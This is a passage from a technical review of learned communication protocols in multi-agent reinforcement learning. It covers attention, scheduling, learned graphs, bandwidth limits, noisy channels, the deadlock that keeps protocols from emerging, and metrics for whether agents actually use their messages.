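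On the hard traffic junction, the silent team succeeded on 74.1% of runs, CommNet on 78.9%, TarMAC with one round of messages on 84.6%, and TarMAC with two rounds on 97.1%. The second round, in which agents can respond to what they have just heard, accounted for 12.5 points of two-round TarMAC's 18.2-point lead over CommNet. Cutting each value from 64 numbers to one made little difference.

In TarMAC, the weights a receiver gives to messages always add up to 1, so it can't ignore every message, although it can put the weight on its own. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that TarMAC did poorly or failed to train in some experiments, and that giving each message an independent weight between 0 and 1 worked better.

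TarMAC does not reduce traffic, because every agent broadcasts to every other and a message takes the same number of bits whatever attention weight it gets. With signatures of 16 numbers and values of 32, each message takes 1,536 bits at 32 bits per number, a third of them for the signature. Das and colleagues also combined attention with IC3Net's gate, which reduced the number of steps in the predator game from 52.4 for IC3Net alone to 41.7 with one round of communication and 35.6 with two.

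### Who gets a shared channel

On a shared radio channel, simultaneous messages can destroy one another, so agents have to take turns. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to allocate the turns by importance. In their system, SchedNet, each agent has three networks:

1. An encoder turns the agent's observation into a short message.
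2. A weight generator turns the same observation into a number that expresses how important the message is.
3. An action selector chooses an action from the agent's own observation and the messages that got through.

Only the *k* agents with the largest weights broadcast at each step. The agents can apply this rule without a central scheduler by using the carrier-sensing method that Wi-Fi uses. Picking the largest weights gives no useful gradient, so a central critic learns to predict the return from the true state and all the weights. Training then adjusts the weight generators to raise the predicted return.

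Kim and colleagues tested SchedNet with four predators chasing a moving prey. Agent 1 saw a five-by-five area, and the others saw three by three. Only one agent could broadcast per step. SchedNet did 43% better than a fixed rotation, measured by the time taken to catch the prey. In a sample of 25 steps, agent 1 broadcast 14 times and the others three or four times each. Choosing the sender at random, with probabilities based on the weights, was only slightly better than the rotation.

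In a second task, each of two agents saw only its partner's situation. SchedNet beat the rotation by 32%. On 18 of 25 steps, the broadcast came from the agent whose partner had farther to go.

A fixed rotation is a weak baseline when one agent has better sensors. A designer could give agent 1 most of the turns, and the predator experiment doesn't show how much a learned schedule would improve on that. The case for learning a schedule is stronger in tasks where different agents have the most important observation at different times.

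### Which links exist

Some teams can choose their links before deployment. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication from Graph Modeling Perspective* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CommFormer, which learns a fixed graph of who sends to whom. CommFormer keeps a table with a score for each sender-receiver pair. Each agent keeps its *k* highest-scoring links, where *k* is a share *S* of the team size. With five agents and *S* = 0.4, each agent keeps two links. Attention combines the messages that arrive.

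Training alternates between improving the agents' networks on the current graph and improving the link scores using separate runs. Gumbel noise added to the scores makes training try different links. After training, the noise is removed and the graph stays fixed.

CommFormer nearly matched a fully connected version across 14 StarCraft maps with 40% of the links. But silent teams also win many of those battles, so the maps where fixed plans failed are a better test. Hu and colleagues report the following win rates on three of them:

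| Map | MAPPO, silent | CommFormer, 40% of links | CommFormer, all links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 88.2% | 89.6% | 93.8% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.3% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.4% | 96.9% | 100% |

The sparse graph closed about a quarter of the gap on the first map, a fifth on the second and three quarters on the third. MAPPO also uses a different network, so communication may not account for the whole gap. Randomly chosen graphs gave widely varying results, so the choice of links matters.

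Each CommFormer link carries the sender's raw observation and its action, so even 40% of the links may carry a lot of data. The agents also choose their actions one after another, which takes time on a slow network. A follow-up, *Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective* (2024), adds a gate that lets each agent decide when to receive, and reports comparable performance in most scenarios. The gate saves transmissions only if the sender learns of the decision before sending.

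### How much to say

An information-bottleneck penalty charges the sender for how much its messages reveal about its history. The training program maximises

E[return] − β I(*h*; *m*),

where I(*h*; *m*) is the mutual information between history and message, and β is the price per bit. The exact value depends on how often the sender uses each message across all histories, which is hard to calculate. Designers therefore choose a reference distribution *r*(*m*) and penalise the average divergence from it:

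E[KL(σ(*m* | *h*) ‖ *r*(*m*))] = I(*h*; *m*) + KL(*p*(*m*) ‖ *r*(*m*)) ≥ I(*h*; *m*).

Here *p*(*m*) is the overall frequency of message *m*. The KL divergence is never negative, so lowering the left-hand side lowers the upper limit on the information sent. Suppose the message is one real number drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, and the reference is the standard normal distribution. The penalty is then ½(μ² + *s*² − 1 − ln *s*²) nats. It is zero if the sender always uses μ = 0 and *s* = 1, which tells the receiver nothing, and about 0.82 nats (1.18 bits) for μ = 1 and *s* = 0.5.

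If the scout's target is in sector 1 with probability 0.85 and in each of the other three sectors with probability 0.05, naming the sector conveys 0.85 bits on average and raises the success rate from 0.85 to 1. This is better than sending nothing if β is below about 0.177. If the four sectors are equally likely, naming the sector conveys two bits and raises the success rate from 0.25 to 1, so it is worthwhile if β is below 0.375.

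The penalty does not change the width of the channel. To save bits, the designer must also shorten the messages, for instance with a small codebook like Farooq and Iqbal's or a direct penalty on length like Kapoor and colleagues'. In *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination*, Seraj, Paleja and colleagues (2024) train robots with different sensors and abilities to exchange binary messages, and report 200 times fewer bits per round than their baselines.

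### Letting the receiver ask

With the methods above, a sender encodes its message without knowing what each receiver lacks. In *HiComm*, the receiver sends a query, and one teammate returns an unaltered slice of its observation. The method requires observations that divide into groups of similar entities, such as subnets containing computers or unit types containing units. Each exchange has five steps:

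1. The receiver turns its observation, and a record of which entities it can see, into a query vector.
2. It compares the query with a learned key for each group and picks a group.
3. It picks the teammate that seems most likely to help with that group.
4. It sends the query and the group's number to that teammate.
5. The teammate picks the best-matching entity in the group that it can see, and returns the entity's address and raw features.

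The selections are discrete, so training uses straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. An additional loss favours entries that the sender has and the receiver lacks, and it fades as the agents come to hold the same information.

Choosing the teammate, subnet and host separately reduces the number of outputs each agent needs. The cyber task has nine subnets with 16 hosts each, and every agent has five teammates, so a single choice over all combinations would need 720 outputs, while three separate choices need 30. The protocol is only partly emergent in the sense used here, because agents learn what to request but the environment fixes what the answer means.

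The comparison covers silent teams that act on partial observations, teams with full observations, and two earlier methods, CACOM and T2MAC, that send encoded messages. In the cyber task, the learners are six attackers facing a fixed defence. These are the rewards with MAPPO:

| Task | Partial | CACOM | T2MAC | HiComm | Full | Gap closed by HiComm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 990 | 1,692 | 1,554 | 1,941 | 2,110 | 85% |
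| SMACv2, protoss | 14.8 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 73% |
| SMACv2, terran | 13.6 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 16.4 | 71% |
| SMACv2, zerg | 12.3 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 13.9 | 14.9 | 62% |
| Football | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 70% |

HiComm also beat both earlier methods on four of the five tasks with IPPO. The exception was the cyber task, where it closed 28% of the gap and T2MAC closed 57%.

Although HiComm closed 85% of the gap in reward, it closed only 5% of the gap in how often the attackers achieved their final aim, which is to disrupt services on machines they control. Over 100 episodes with MAPPO, the silent team did this 232 times, HiComm 246 times and the fully informed team 497 times. Most of HiComm's extra reward must therefore have come from other kinds of damage.

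Small changes to the design could make a team that communicated do worse than a silent one. With MAPPO, replacing the separate choices of subnet and host with a single choice among all 144 hosts cut the cyber reward from 1,941 to 690. Leaving the query network untrained cut it to 618. The silent team earned 990.

The claim of up to 23 times less traffic comes from the SMACv2 terran battles with MAPPO, where each receiver got 155.82 KB per episode with T2MAC and 6.83 KB with HiComm. Against CACOM, the reduction was about 5.4 times on the same task and 1.5 times in football with MAPPO. *HiComm* calculates the traffic per episode by multiplying the payload per step by the episode length.

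That definition leaves out the query, which is sent in the other direction. In the cyber task, 7.7 KB over 500 steps is about 15 bytes per step, so a query of four 32-bit numbers would roughly double the traffic. A query of 16 such numbers would shrink the reduction in traffic relative to T2MAC from 17-fold to just over threefold.

Asking has another drawback when only the sender can tell that something has happened. Always asking is then less efficient than waiting for a report, as in Becker and colleagues' rover example.

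### Lost, late and noisy messages

Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that most methods assume instant and reliable delivery with unlimited bandwidth. In *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate over Imperfect Channels* (2023), Weil, Ekinci and colleagues studied what happens when messages collide. Their channel has a fixed number of slots. Each message occupies a random block of slots, and the channel drops all messages that overlap.

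Long messages collide more often than short ones. In a channel of 512 slots, a 128-slot message has four possible positions and a 32-slot message has sixteen. If five cars all transmit, a given long message has a 32% chance ((3/4)⁴) of avoiding a collision, and a given short one has a 77% chance ((15/16)⁴). On the easy traffic junction, cars succeeded on 87% of runs with short messages and 65% with long ones. When no messages were lost, cars using long messages succeeded on 97% of runs.

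Weil and colleagues also let agents choose the length of each message. This helped in a game where four agents each saw a quarter of a handwritten digit and had to name the digit. In the traffic task, agents that chose the length averaged 83%, worse than agents that always sent short messages, and results varied greatly between training runs.

In the digit game, agents learned to use message length as a signal. Agents that chose among four lengths but sent only zeros did better than agents that learned the content and sent it at random lengths. The choice of length can carry up to two bits per message, which a designer who counts only the content would miss.

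Noise alters messages without removing them. Seraj and colleagues' robots performed 4.57% worse than with a perfect channel when the signal was only about twice as strong as the noise. Agents can also learn which messages to distrust. In ADMAC, which the survey describes, a receiver scores each message's reliability from 0 to 1 and uses the score to scale the message's influence on its choice of action.

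Researchers have studied delay less. Wittner describes a method for messages that always arrive a fixed number of steps late. Recurrent memory lets an agent combine several of these messages. The effect of delay also depends on what agents send. If a car moves one cell per step, a report of its position that arrives three steps late may be off by three cells, but a report of its planned route may still be correct.

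With gating, a receiver cannot tell a lost message from a closed gate. An agent that has sent a query, however, can detect that the answer is missing and either ask again or act cautiously, but querying takes two transmissions and a longer wait.

### Bits allowed and bits used

Some papers report the rate that the channel allows, and others report the bits their agents actually sent. The two can differ widely for the same task. With the scout's uneven target, all of these counts describe protocols under which the driver always succeeds:

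| What is counted | Bits per run |
|---|---|
| Rate of the two-bit channel | 2.00 |
| Average length with codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 | 1.25 |
| Information about the sector that reaches the driver | 0.85 |
| Bits sent if silence means sector 1 and other sectors take two bits | 0.30 |

The last count is lower than the information conveyed because silence also informs the driver. A paper could correctly report either 2 bits or 0.30, and a reader comparing the two would see a sevenfold saving that comes mostly from how the bits were counted.

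SchedNet reports how much the channel allows agents to send. In one predator experiment, one agent per step could send two 16-bit numbers, or 32 bits, whatever the numbers conveyed. Hu and colleagues count links. *HiComm* counts data received over an episode, so a team that loses quickly can appear to communicate little because its episode is short. Weil and colleagues report both the maximum message length and the average length used. In an unlimited channel, agents that could send messages of length four averaged 2.68.

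Counting a message once per receiver can also overstate the traffic that broadcasting creates. In the cyber task, *HiComm* reports over 1,000 times less traffic than full observation. On a radio channel, one broadcast could reach five teammates at once, which would lower that factor to a little over 200.

For a link with a hard limit, the designer needs to know the largest number of bits sent in any step, because the average can be low even when some steps exceed what the link can carry. Average use matters more when the constraint is battery life or a data bill. In both cases, the count should include queries, addresses, signatures and any exchange needed to settle whose turn it is.

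### Matching the method to the task

If the team is small and sending messages takes few resources, broadcasting at every step is a reasonable start. Attention is worth adding when agents need different information, but it requires a relevance score for every pair of agents, which Wittner identifies as an obstacle in large teams. A second round of messages may help more, if there is time for one.

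A gate suits teams that need to limit transmissions and have a reliable link, provided the training reward penalizes each transmission. A schedule suits a channel that only a few agents can use at once, though a fixed rotation may be enough if all the agents' observations are about equally important. A learned graph suits teams with stable roles and links that are expensive to install, but it suits moving agents less well. Wittner notes that sparse graphs can delay information from distant agents even when other agents relay it.

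Bottleneck penalties and short discrete messages suit low-rate links, and short messages also help where transmissions collide. Queries work well when receivers can tell what they are missing and observations have a clear structure. When only the sender can recognise an urgent event, it should be able to report it without being asked.

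## Why learned protocols fail to appear, and what helps

Limiting traffic helps only a team that already has a protocol, and many teams never find one. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents often fail to use the channel at all. The hardest part is starting to use it meaningfully, because agents that do can then find at least a locally good protocol.

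### The deadlock in numbers

Take any of the codes that always succeed for the scout and the driver. Suppose the scout follows it with probability *a* and otherwise sends a random message, while the driver follows it with probability *b* and otherwise picks a random sector. If both follow the code, the driver succeeds. Otherwise it is right a quarter of the time, so

success = 1/4 + (3/4)*ab*.

The agents are deadlocked when *a* and *b* are both 0, because neither gains by changing alone. When both are 0.01, the success rate rises only from 0.25 to 0.250075. A designer would need about 33 million runs to reduce the standard error of a measured success rate to the size of that gain.

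A slight accidental link between sectors and messages can still break this deadlock, but unequal odds can make it stable. Suppose the target is in sector 1 with probability 0.85 and in each other sector with probability 0.05, and a driver that isn't following the code goes to sector 1. Then

success = 0.85 + *b*(0.75*a* − 0.6).

Listening makes the team do worse until *a* exceeds 0.8. If the scout follows the code only half the time, the driver learns to ignore its messages, and the deadlock returns. Eccles and colleagues make the general point that if a task has a single, deterministic best policy without communication, the listener should ignore any sender whose messages are close to random. Many training programs also reward agents for acting unpredictably so that they keep exploring, which makes the sender's messages more random.

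Researchers call this a joint exploration problem because both agents have to change together, in matching ways. Giving each agent a better optimiser would not help at the deadlock, since neither can improve by changing alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes the broader difficulty as equilibrium selection, in which separate learners must settle on the same one of several equally good joint choices.

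The deadlock arises only when both the sender and the receiver play their roles poorly. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) analysed a sender that learns by tabular Q-learning while the receiver always knows the sender's current rule and responds optimally. The sender sees a number, the receiver guesses it, and both lose the square of the error. Even a sender that started with uninformative messages learned informative ones. In the main calibration, every stable outcome achieved at least 98% of the gain from full disclosure. The squared error helps because the receiver's best guess shifts with every slight change in its beliefs. By contrast, the driver with unequal odds doesn't change its choice until the messages are already good.

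A failed run may have been stopped too early rather than deadlocked. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) trained five policy-gradient methods on Speaker–Listener with 25 seeds each. None came near the target return of −10, and their average returns were between −25.6 and −25.9. But training lasted only 750,000 steps, while Chauhan and Bera's collapsed codebooks took about two million to recover on a different task.

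### Two bits in three robot arenas

Chauhan and Bera compared a learned sender with an engineered one to find out whether failures come from the channel or from the search for a protocol. Both senders could send one of four symbols, or two bits, per decision. The engineered sender uses a hand-written rule to encode the hidden value, but the receiver still has to learn how to act on the symbol. The learned sender picks its symbol from a codebook of four vectors and trains on gradients from the receiver, as in DIAL.

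The simulated tasks differ in physical coupling, which is how strongly the agents' bodies act on one another. In each task, one agent sees which of four equally likely values applies, and the other must act on it:

- **Uncoupled.** An aerial observer sees which sector holds the goal, and a ground vehicle must drive there. The vehicle can sense the goal only within 0.7 metres.
- **Partially coupled.** Two robot arms lift a bar and carry it to a target that only one of them sees. Watching the bar would show the other arm where its partner was steering, so the researchers removed the bar and the partner's hand from that arm's observations.
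- **Rigidly coupled.** Two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles, so each can sense the other's movements through its own joints.

All teams trained for 15 million steps with IPPO. The table shows mean success rates over 25 seeds:

| Arena | No rate limit | Engineered, 2 bits | Learned, 2 bits | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| Partially coupled | 0.984 | 0.936 | 0.562 | 0.494 |
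| Rigidly coupled | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

No channel helped the humanoids, because the silent team already succeeded almost every time. Both senders did well in the uncoupled arena, where the silent team scored zero. That score is a weak baseline, because the trained vehicles had learned to stand still. Chauhan and Bera instead measure the learned sender's gain against the 24.2% success rate of a hand-written vehicle that drives to one sector and looks for the goal.

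The two senders performed differently only on the bar task. The engineered sender beat the learned one by 0.374, with a 95% margin of 0.125. The learned sender beat silence by 0.068, with a margin of 0.163, so it may have been no better than silence. Individual runs tended to end either near full success or far below it, which the averages hide. Averaging only the middle half of the runs gives 1.000 for the engineered sender, 0.482 for the learned one and 0.368 for silence.

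Two bits were enough for the engineered sender, so the channel's width can't explain the gap. The training method explains part of it. RIAL's success rate of 0.691 on the same task was reliably better than silence but 0.245 below the engineered sender's. Giving the learners a centralised critic with MAPPO did not help, as the learned sender scored 0.531 over 11 seeds.

The driver with unequal odds suggests one possible reason why a protocol was harder to find on the bar task than in the uncoupled arena, though the study did not test it. Silent arms succeed about half the time, so an arm that starts obeying a poor signal risks succeeding less often, a risk the stationary vehicle does not face.

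Chauhan and Bera conclude more broadly that physical coupling determines how useful a channel is. The evidence for this is weaker than for the gap between senders, because the three arenas also differ in their robots and tasks. The researchers could have kept both the same by running the bar task with the bar visible and then hidden, but they measured only the hidden version. Even that comparison would have tested the effect of what the arm can see rather than physical coupling, since the forces passing through the bar are the same in both versions. The results also come from one simulator and one family of optimisers, with no training runs longer than 15 million steps except those that started from an already trained team.

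### Starting with a trained listener

Chauhan and Bera used those exceptions to test where learning breaks down. They took the final networks from runs with the engineered sender, reset the codebook, and trained a learned sender from there. The receiver already responded to symbols, but the sender had never learned to choose one. These warm-started teams reached 0.857 on the bar task, compared with 0.562 for teams trained from scratch. Of the 25 seeds, 16 improved, 2 got worse and 7 stayed the same.

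This result shows that the learned channel can carry a useful protocol and that the protocol survives continued training. Chauhan and Bera infer by elimination that the learners have trouble discovering such a protocol. That inference fits both the deadlock and Calvano and colleagues' result for a sender with a competent receiver.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The warm-started agents inherited skill at moving the bar as well as a receiver that listened, and they had trained for 30 million steps instead of 15 million. A fairer control would start from a trained silent team and give it the same extra steps. If that team also reached about 0.86, the movement skills or the additional training would explain the gain. The estimated improvement also changed with more seeds, from 0.372 with 12 to 0.272 with 16 and 0.295 with 25, so a small study could easily have overstated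 it.

Designers can also use an engineered sender to test the receiver. If the receiver can't learn to use clear, hand-written messages, changing how the sender learns won't help.

### What a limited message should describe

Chauhan and Bera also proved that when the rate is too low to send everything useful, an optimal message depends on the sender's observation only through its effect on the receiver's advantage, meaning how much better each of the receiver's actions is than the alternatives.

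The proof shows that an optimal message reveals nothing about the sender's history that is irrelevant to what the receiver should do. If a message did include such a detail, the sender could replace it with a random draw and the receiver would do just as well. The message would then carry less information, leaving more of the limited rate for something useful.

A code that describes the state as accurately as possible can break this rule. In a small task that Chauhan and Bera solved exactly, the best code for reconstructing the state scored 0.906, while the best code for the task scored 1 at the same rate. Communication could add 0.20 to the score in total, so the reconstruction code lost 47% of the possible gain. This percentage would differ in other tasks.

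The learned code in the uncoupled arena partly followed the theorem. Guessing the goal's sector from the current symbol was 17.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common sector. For the direction the vehicle needed to steer, the improvement was 16.7 points. The sector stays fixed during a run, but the steering direction changes as the vehicle moves, so the messages partly tracked what the receiver should do next.

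These codes worked only within the team that had learned them. The uncoupled teams succeeded on 98.0% of runs in self-play but on 14.4% in cross-play, which covered all 600 ordered pairings of different seeds. The hand-written vehicle with no channel succeeded on 24.2%, so messages from an unfamiliar partner were worse than no messages.

If the teams had only attached different symbols to the same meanings, swapping the symbols should have recovered most of the loss. The best single relabelling recovered 17.3% of it, and a scrambled control recovered 8.6%. Chauhan and Bera also prove that, under certain conditions, optimal protocols differ only in their labels, though the labels may change with the context. The experiment could not test this properly because runs end as soon as the vehicle succeeds, which left almost no data for two of the four contexts.

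### Rewards for signalling and listening

One way out of the deadlock is to pay each agent for communicating before communication helps the task. Eccles and colleagues give the sender a bonus for positive signalling, so that its messages depend on what it has observed:

signalling bonus = λH(*m*) − (H(*m* | *h*) − H\*)².

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. H(*m*) is high when the sender uses all its messages about equally often overall. H(*m* | *h*) is the unpredictability that remains once the sender's history is known. It would be zero if each history always produced the same message, but rewarding that directly led to poor solutions, so the bonus rewards values near a moderate target, H\*. The weight λ balances the two terms.

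The receiver gets a bonus for positive listening:

listening bonus = Σₐ |π(*a* | *h*) − π(*a* | *h* without messages)|.

The listener's bonus measures how much messages change the listener's action probabilities. Both bonuses only get the agents to use the channel, after which the task reward can improve the protocol. Neither rewards good communication, and most ways of reacting to messages hurt the team.

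In one test, the speaker and the listener each saw a handwritten digit, and the listener had to name the sum. Without messages it can be right only 10% of the time. In the other, Treasure Hunt, one agent could easily find which of four tunnels held treasure but could not reach it, while its partner could reach it but would have to search. A run counted as good if its final reward was above 0.2 in the digit game, or above the best of 50 silent runs in Treasure Hunt. There were 50 runs for each setting:

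| Bonus | Digit sums, good runs | Treasure Hunt, good runs | Treasure Hunt, mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much each agent could gain by using the channel. The signalling bonus raised the listener's possible gain first, and the listening bonus raised the speaker's first. This fits the deadlock explanation, in which improving one partner gives the other something to learn. Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener did not help. A speaker can influence the listener with messages that don't depend on what the speaker sees, and the listener learns nothing from such messages.

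The bonuses did not guarantee a good protocol. In Treasure Hunt, many teams settled for reporting on a single tunnel and left the partner to search the others.

The signalling bonus can even conflict with the task. Suppose the target is in sector 1 with probability 0.85 and in each of the other three sectors with probability 0.05, and the scout uses all four messages equally often. Each message is then sent in 25% of all runs. The target is outside sector 1 in only 15% of runs, so each message is sent with the target in sector 1 in at least 10% of all runs, and with the target in any other given sector in at most 5%. The driver should therefore go to sector 1 whatever message it receives, which makes the channel useless. In practice the task reward counteracts this effect, but the example shows why λ matters.

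Later tests by other researchers gave mixed results. Lin and colleagues found that the bonuses raised the score from 0.174 to 0.729 in their two-door game, but only from 0.099 to 0.142 in their photograph game. They also say that the method needs a lot of tuning for each task. In Chauhan and Bera's uncoupled arena, a sender with the bonuses succeeded on 93.1% of runs, compared with 98.3% for an ordinary learned sender. Chauhan and Bera did not try the bonuses on the bar task, where ordinary learning failed.

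### Messages trained to describe observations

Lin and colleagues' own remedy is to train senders to reconstruct their observations instead of to earn reward, so the sender no longer takes part in the search for a protocol. This worked better than the signalling and listening bonuses in both of those games. In a third game, three agents searching a 15-by-15 grid for a goal took an average of 169 steps without a channel, 185 with messages learned from reward, 158 with the bonuses and 104 with reconstruction.

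The theorem on optimal messages shows that reconstruction can use bits on information the driver doesn't need. Suppose the scout sees the target's sector and one of four equally likely weather patterns, and can send two bits. If the weather fills most of the image, the most accurate reconstruction may use both bits on the weather, and the driver then succeeds a quarter of the time. The driver would succeed half the time with one bit about each, and every time with two bits about the sector. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents describe what they see indiscriminately and may fail when they need to be selective.

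Their experiments did not limit the rate much. In the door game, a message had ten bits, enough for 1,024 different descriptions. The method can still work at a lower rate, and Chauhan and Bera's two-bit version reached 93.1% in the uncoupled arena. Reconstruction is therefore a good first choice when the rate is high or the sender sees little besides the useful fact. It is riskier when the rate is low and the useful fact is one detail of a rich observation.

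*Dreamer-CPC* (2026) includes a test in which reward cannot train the sender. A stationary agent that earns nothing sees where a reward lies on a four-by-four grid, and a second agent has to find it. The sender's messages can become informative only through learning to represent observations. The test is an easy case for this kind of method, though, because the sender sees only the reward's location and has nothing irrelevant to describe.

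Other recent methods try to make descriptions more selective or more stable. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds only the messages needed to recover the state, and reports better reconstruction and performance than earlier communication methods. *SCALE-COMM* (2026) trains compact messages without reward and introduces them through a curriculum. It warns that, early in training, learning to represent observations can interfere with learning to act. Lin and colleagues got worse results when they also trained their senders on reward, and suspected a similar conflict.

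### Pretraining messages for many tasks

A description that doesn't depend on reward can serve several tasks. Jayalath, Morad and Prorok (2024), in *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication*, train one encoder per environment and reuse it:

1. They collect a million steps of observations by acting at random or sampling possible observations, without using any reward.
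2. They train an autoencoder to compress the whole team's observations into one vector of fixed size and reconstruct them from it.
3. They freeze the encoder.
4. For each new task, every agent encodes the observations it receives from its teammates together with its own, and learns only how to act on the result.

They tested this on a cooking game, a search for targets and a pursuit game, with five seeds each. Teams using the method beat both silent teams and teams that reused an encoder trained on the reward of a different task. The results support reusing a general encoder, but they don't show that it matches a specialised one, because the experiment did not include an encoder trained on the same task. In the search game, an encoder pretrained with one to three agents still helped teams of four and five, but it helped teams of ten less.

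Jayalath and colleagues also proved a bound on the loss of return from imperfect reconstruction. If the pooled observations determine the state and a change of size *x* in the state never changes the expected return by more than *Kx*, then a reconstruction error of size ε reduces the expected return by at most *K*ε. The bound is weak when *K* is large, as in the driver example, where a small error that turns sector 3 into sector 2 loses the entire reward.

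The method avoids the deadlock because the sender has nothing to discover. In the experiments, every agent received all its teammates' observations, so the encoder compressed the input to each policy but did not reduce the amount of data sent between agents. The method suits teams with plenty of bandwidth and many tasks in one environment. Random exploration may miss rare states, which the encoder would then describe poorly.

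### Channels that agents have to find

The joint search is even harder when the channel works only in certain places, as with satellites that need a clear line of sight. Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues studied this with a maze in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The receiver must leave by one of two exits, and only the sender, in another room, knows which is correct. The two agents can communicate only when both stand in working phone booths. The right exit gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −0.5, so guessing earns 0.25 on average.

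The agents get no reward for reaching the booths until they have a protocol, and they can't develop a protocol until they reach the booths. Five standard methods, including two with centralised training, never got past guessing. Lo and colleagues split the problem in two. They first add a bonus for the mutual information between the sender's action and the receiver's next observation:

*r* = *r*_task + β I(*a*_sender ; *o*_receiver).

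In most places the sender can convey no information, because nothing it does changes what the receiver sees. In the booths, choosing between two hints with equal probability conveys one bit. The agents first learn where the channel is, using a method that discourages them from giving the hints a meaning too early. They then switch to DIAL to develop the protocol. Over four seeds, these agents did much better than guessing, and removing either the bonus or DIAL reduced their performance to the level of guessing.

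A designer who knows where the booths are could reward the agents for going there, and in the experiments this also led them to a booth. But when several booths worked, a fixed reward led the sender to a nearer, noisy one, while the information bonus favoured the one that never lost a message.

The bonus requires a simulator that can try out the sender's possible actions and check what the receiver would see. It also rewards any visible effect, so in an open space a sender could collect it by moving about in front of its partner. The maze avoids this problem by keeping the agents in separate rooms.

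### Sharing plans

Designers can also help by giving the sender something useful to summarise. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* tested this on a grid where two agents had to occupy different goals within 200 steps. There were two goals, and each agent saw only objects up to two cells away. In the simple version, each agent's network produced an action and a one-bit message. In the plan-sharing version, a learned model of the world simulated the agent's next three steps, and a second network compressed that plan into a message.

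| Grid | Silent | Learned one-bit message | Shared plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 by 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

Chauhan and Bera object that the rates were unequal, and the difference was large. A plan message had eight parts with eight possible symbols each, or 24 bits. The plan-sharing team might have done better because it could send more information.

More bits would probably not have made the simple version work. When its designers widened its messages, teams got past a 1% success rate only with a single symbol with two or three possible values. With five or more values, or with several symbols per step, every team failed. A wider channel gives the learners more to search through, and these experiments ran on limited computing power. The experiments did not test a plan compressed into one bit, which would separate the benefit of planning from that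 of the higher bit rate.

The engineered protocol in this comparison is also emergent by the definition used here. Its designers chose the structure of the plan message, but the agents learned its symbols from task reward, and nobody assigned them a meaning. The result is therefore better evidence that the sender's design matters than that learned protocols can't work.

The task can be solved without communication, even though the silent team scored 0%. Each agent knows its own coordinates, so a hand-written agent with enough memory could sweep either grid, note both goals, and still have time to reach one. If agent 1 always takes the goal in the lower-numbered row, or the lower-numbered column when the rows are equal, and agent 2 takes the other, they succeed every time without a message, though a channel could help them finish sooner.

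## Checking that agents use their messages

A team with a channel can earn more than a team without one even if its agents don't use their messages. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a channel also adds capacity to the agents' networks, which may help them learn even if the messages give them no information. But Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, accept a higher reward as sufficient evidence of communication. This is safe only if the team without a channel had an equally large network and trained equally well.

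Comparing the rewards of two communicating teams also doesn't show which has the better protocol. The agents in the higher-scoring team may just act better. IC3Net, for example, beat CommNet largely because it was trained on individual rewards.

### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues divide communication into two conditions. An agent shows positive signalling if the messages it sends over a run depend statistically on its observations or its actions. A receiver with policy π shows positive listening if there is at least one message *m* from a teammate for which

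‖π(*o*, *m*) − π(*o*, 0)‖ > 0,

where 0 is a message of zeros and the distance compares the trajectories the policy is expected to follow. Most networks with a message input meet both conditions slightly, so the useful question is how much signalling and listening there is. Three common measures answer it with mutual information, I:

- Speaker consistency is I(*m*; *a*_sender), between a message and the sender's own next action. It measures signalling.
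- Instantaneous coordination is I(*m*; *a*_receiver), between a message and the receiver's next action, with the probabilities counted over many runs. It is meant to measure listening.
- The causal influence of communication (CIC) also concerns the receiver's next action, but here the experimenter inserts the messages. For a receiver with history *h*,

CIC(*h*) = Σₘ *q*(*m*) Σₐ π(*a* | *h*, *m*) log₂ [π(*a* | *h*, *m*) / π̄(*a* | *h*)].

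Here *q*(*m*) is the weight given to message *m*, and π̄(*a* | *h*) = Σₘ *q*(*m*) π(*a* | *h*, *m*) is the receiver's policy averaged over messages. A team's CIC is the average over many histories. Unlike private information flow, CIC can detect a working protocol, because it changes only the message and keeps the rest of the receiver's history fixed.

Lowe and colleagues' algorithm sets *q* to the sender's probability of sending each message in that situation. A well-trained scout always sends the same message for a given sector, so *q* would be 1 for that message and 0 for the others, and CIC would be zero even if the driver obeyed every message. The table below therefore gives all four messages equal weight. It measures signalling as the information that messages carry about the sector, because the scout takes no action and so its speaker consistency is zero under any protocol.

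| Scout and driver | Signalling (bits) | Instantaneous coordination (bits) | CIC (bits) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working protocol | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Scout names the sector, driver always goes to sector 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Scout names the sector, driver sees the target and ignores the message | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Scout shifts the code by a clock that both can see | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Driver goes to the sector after the one named | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
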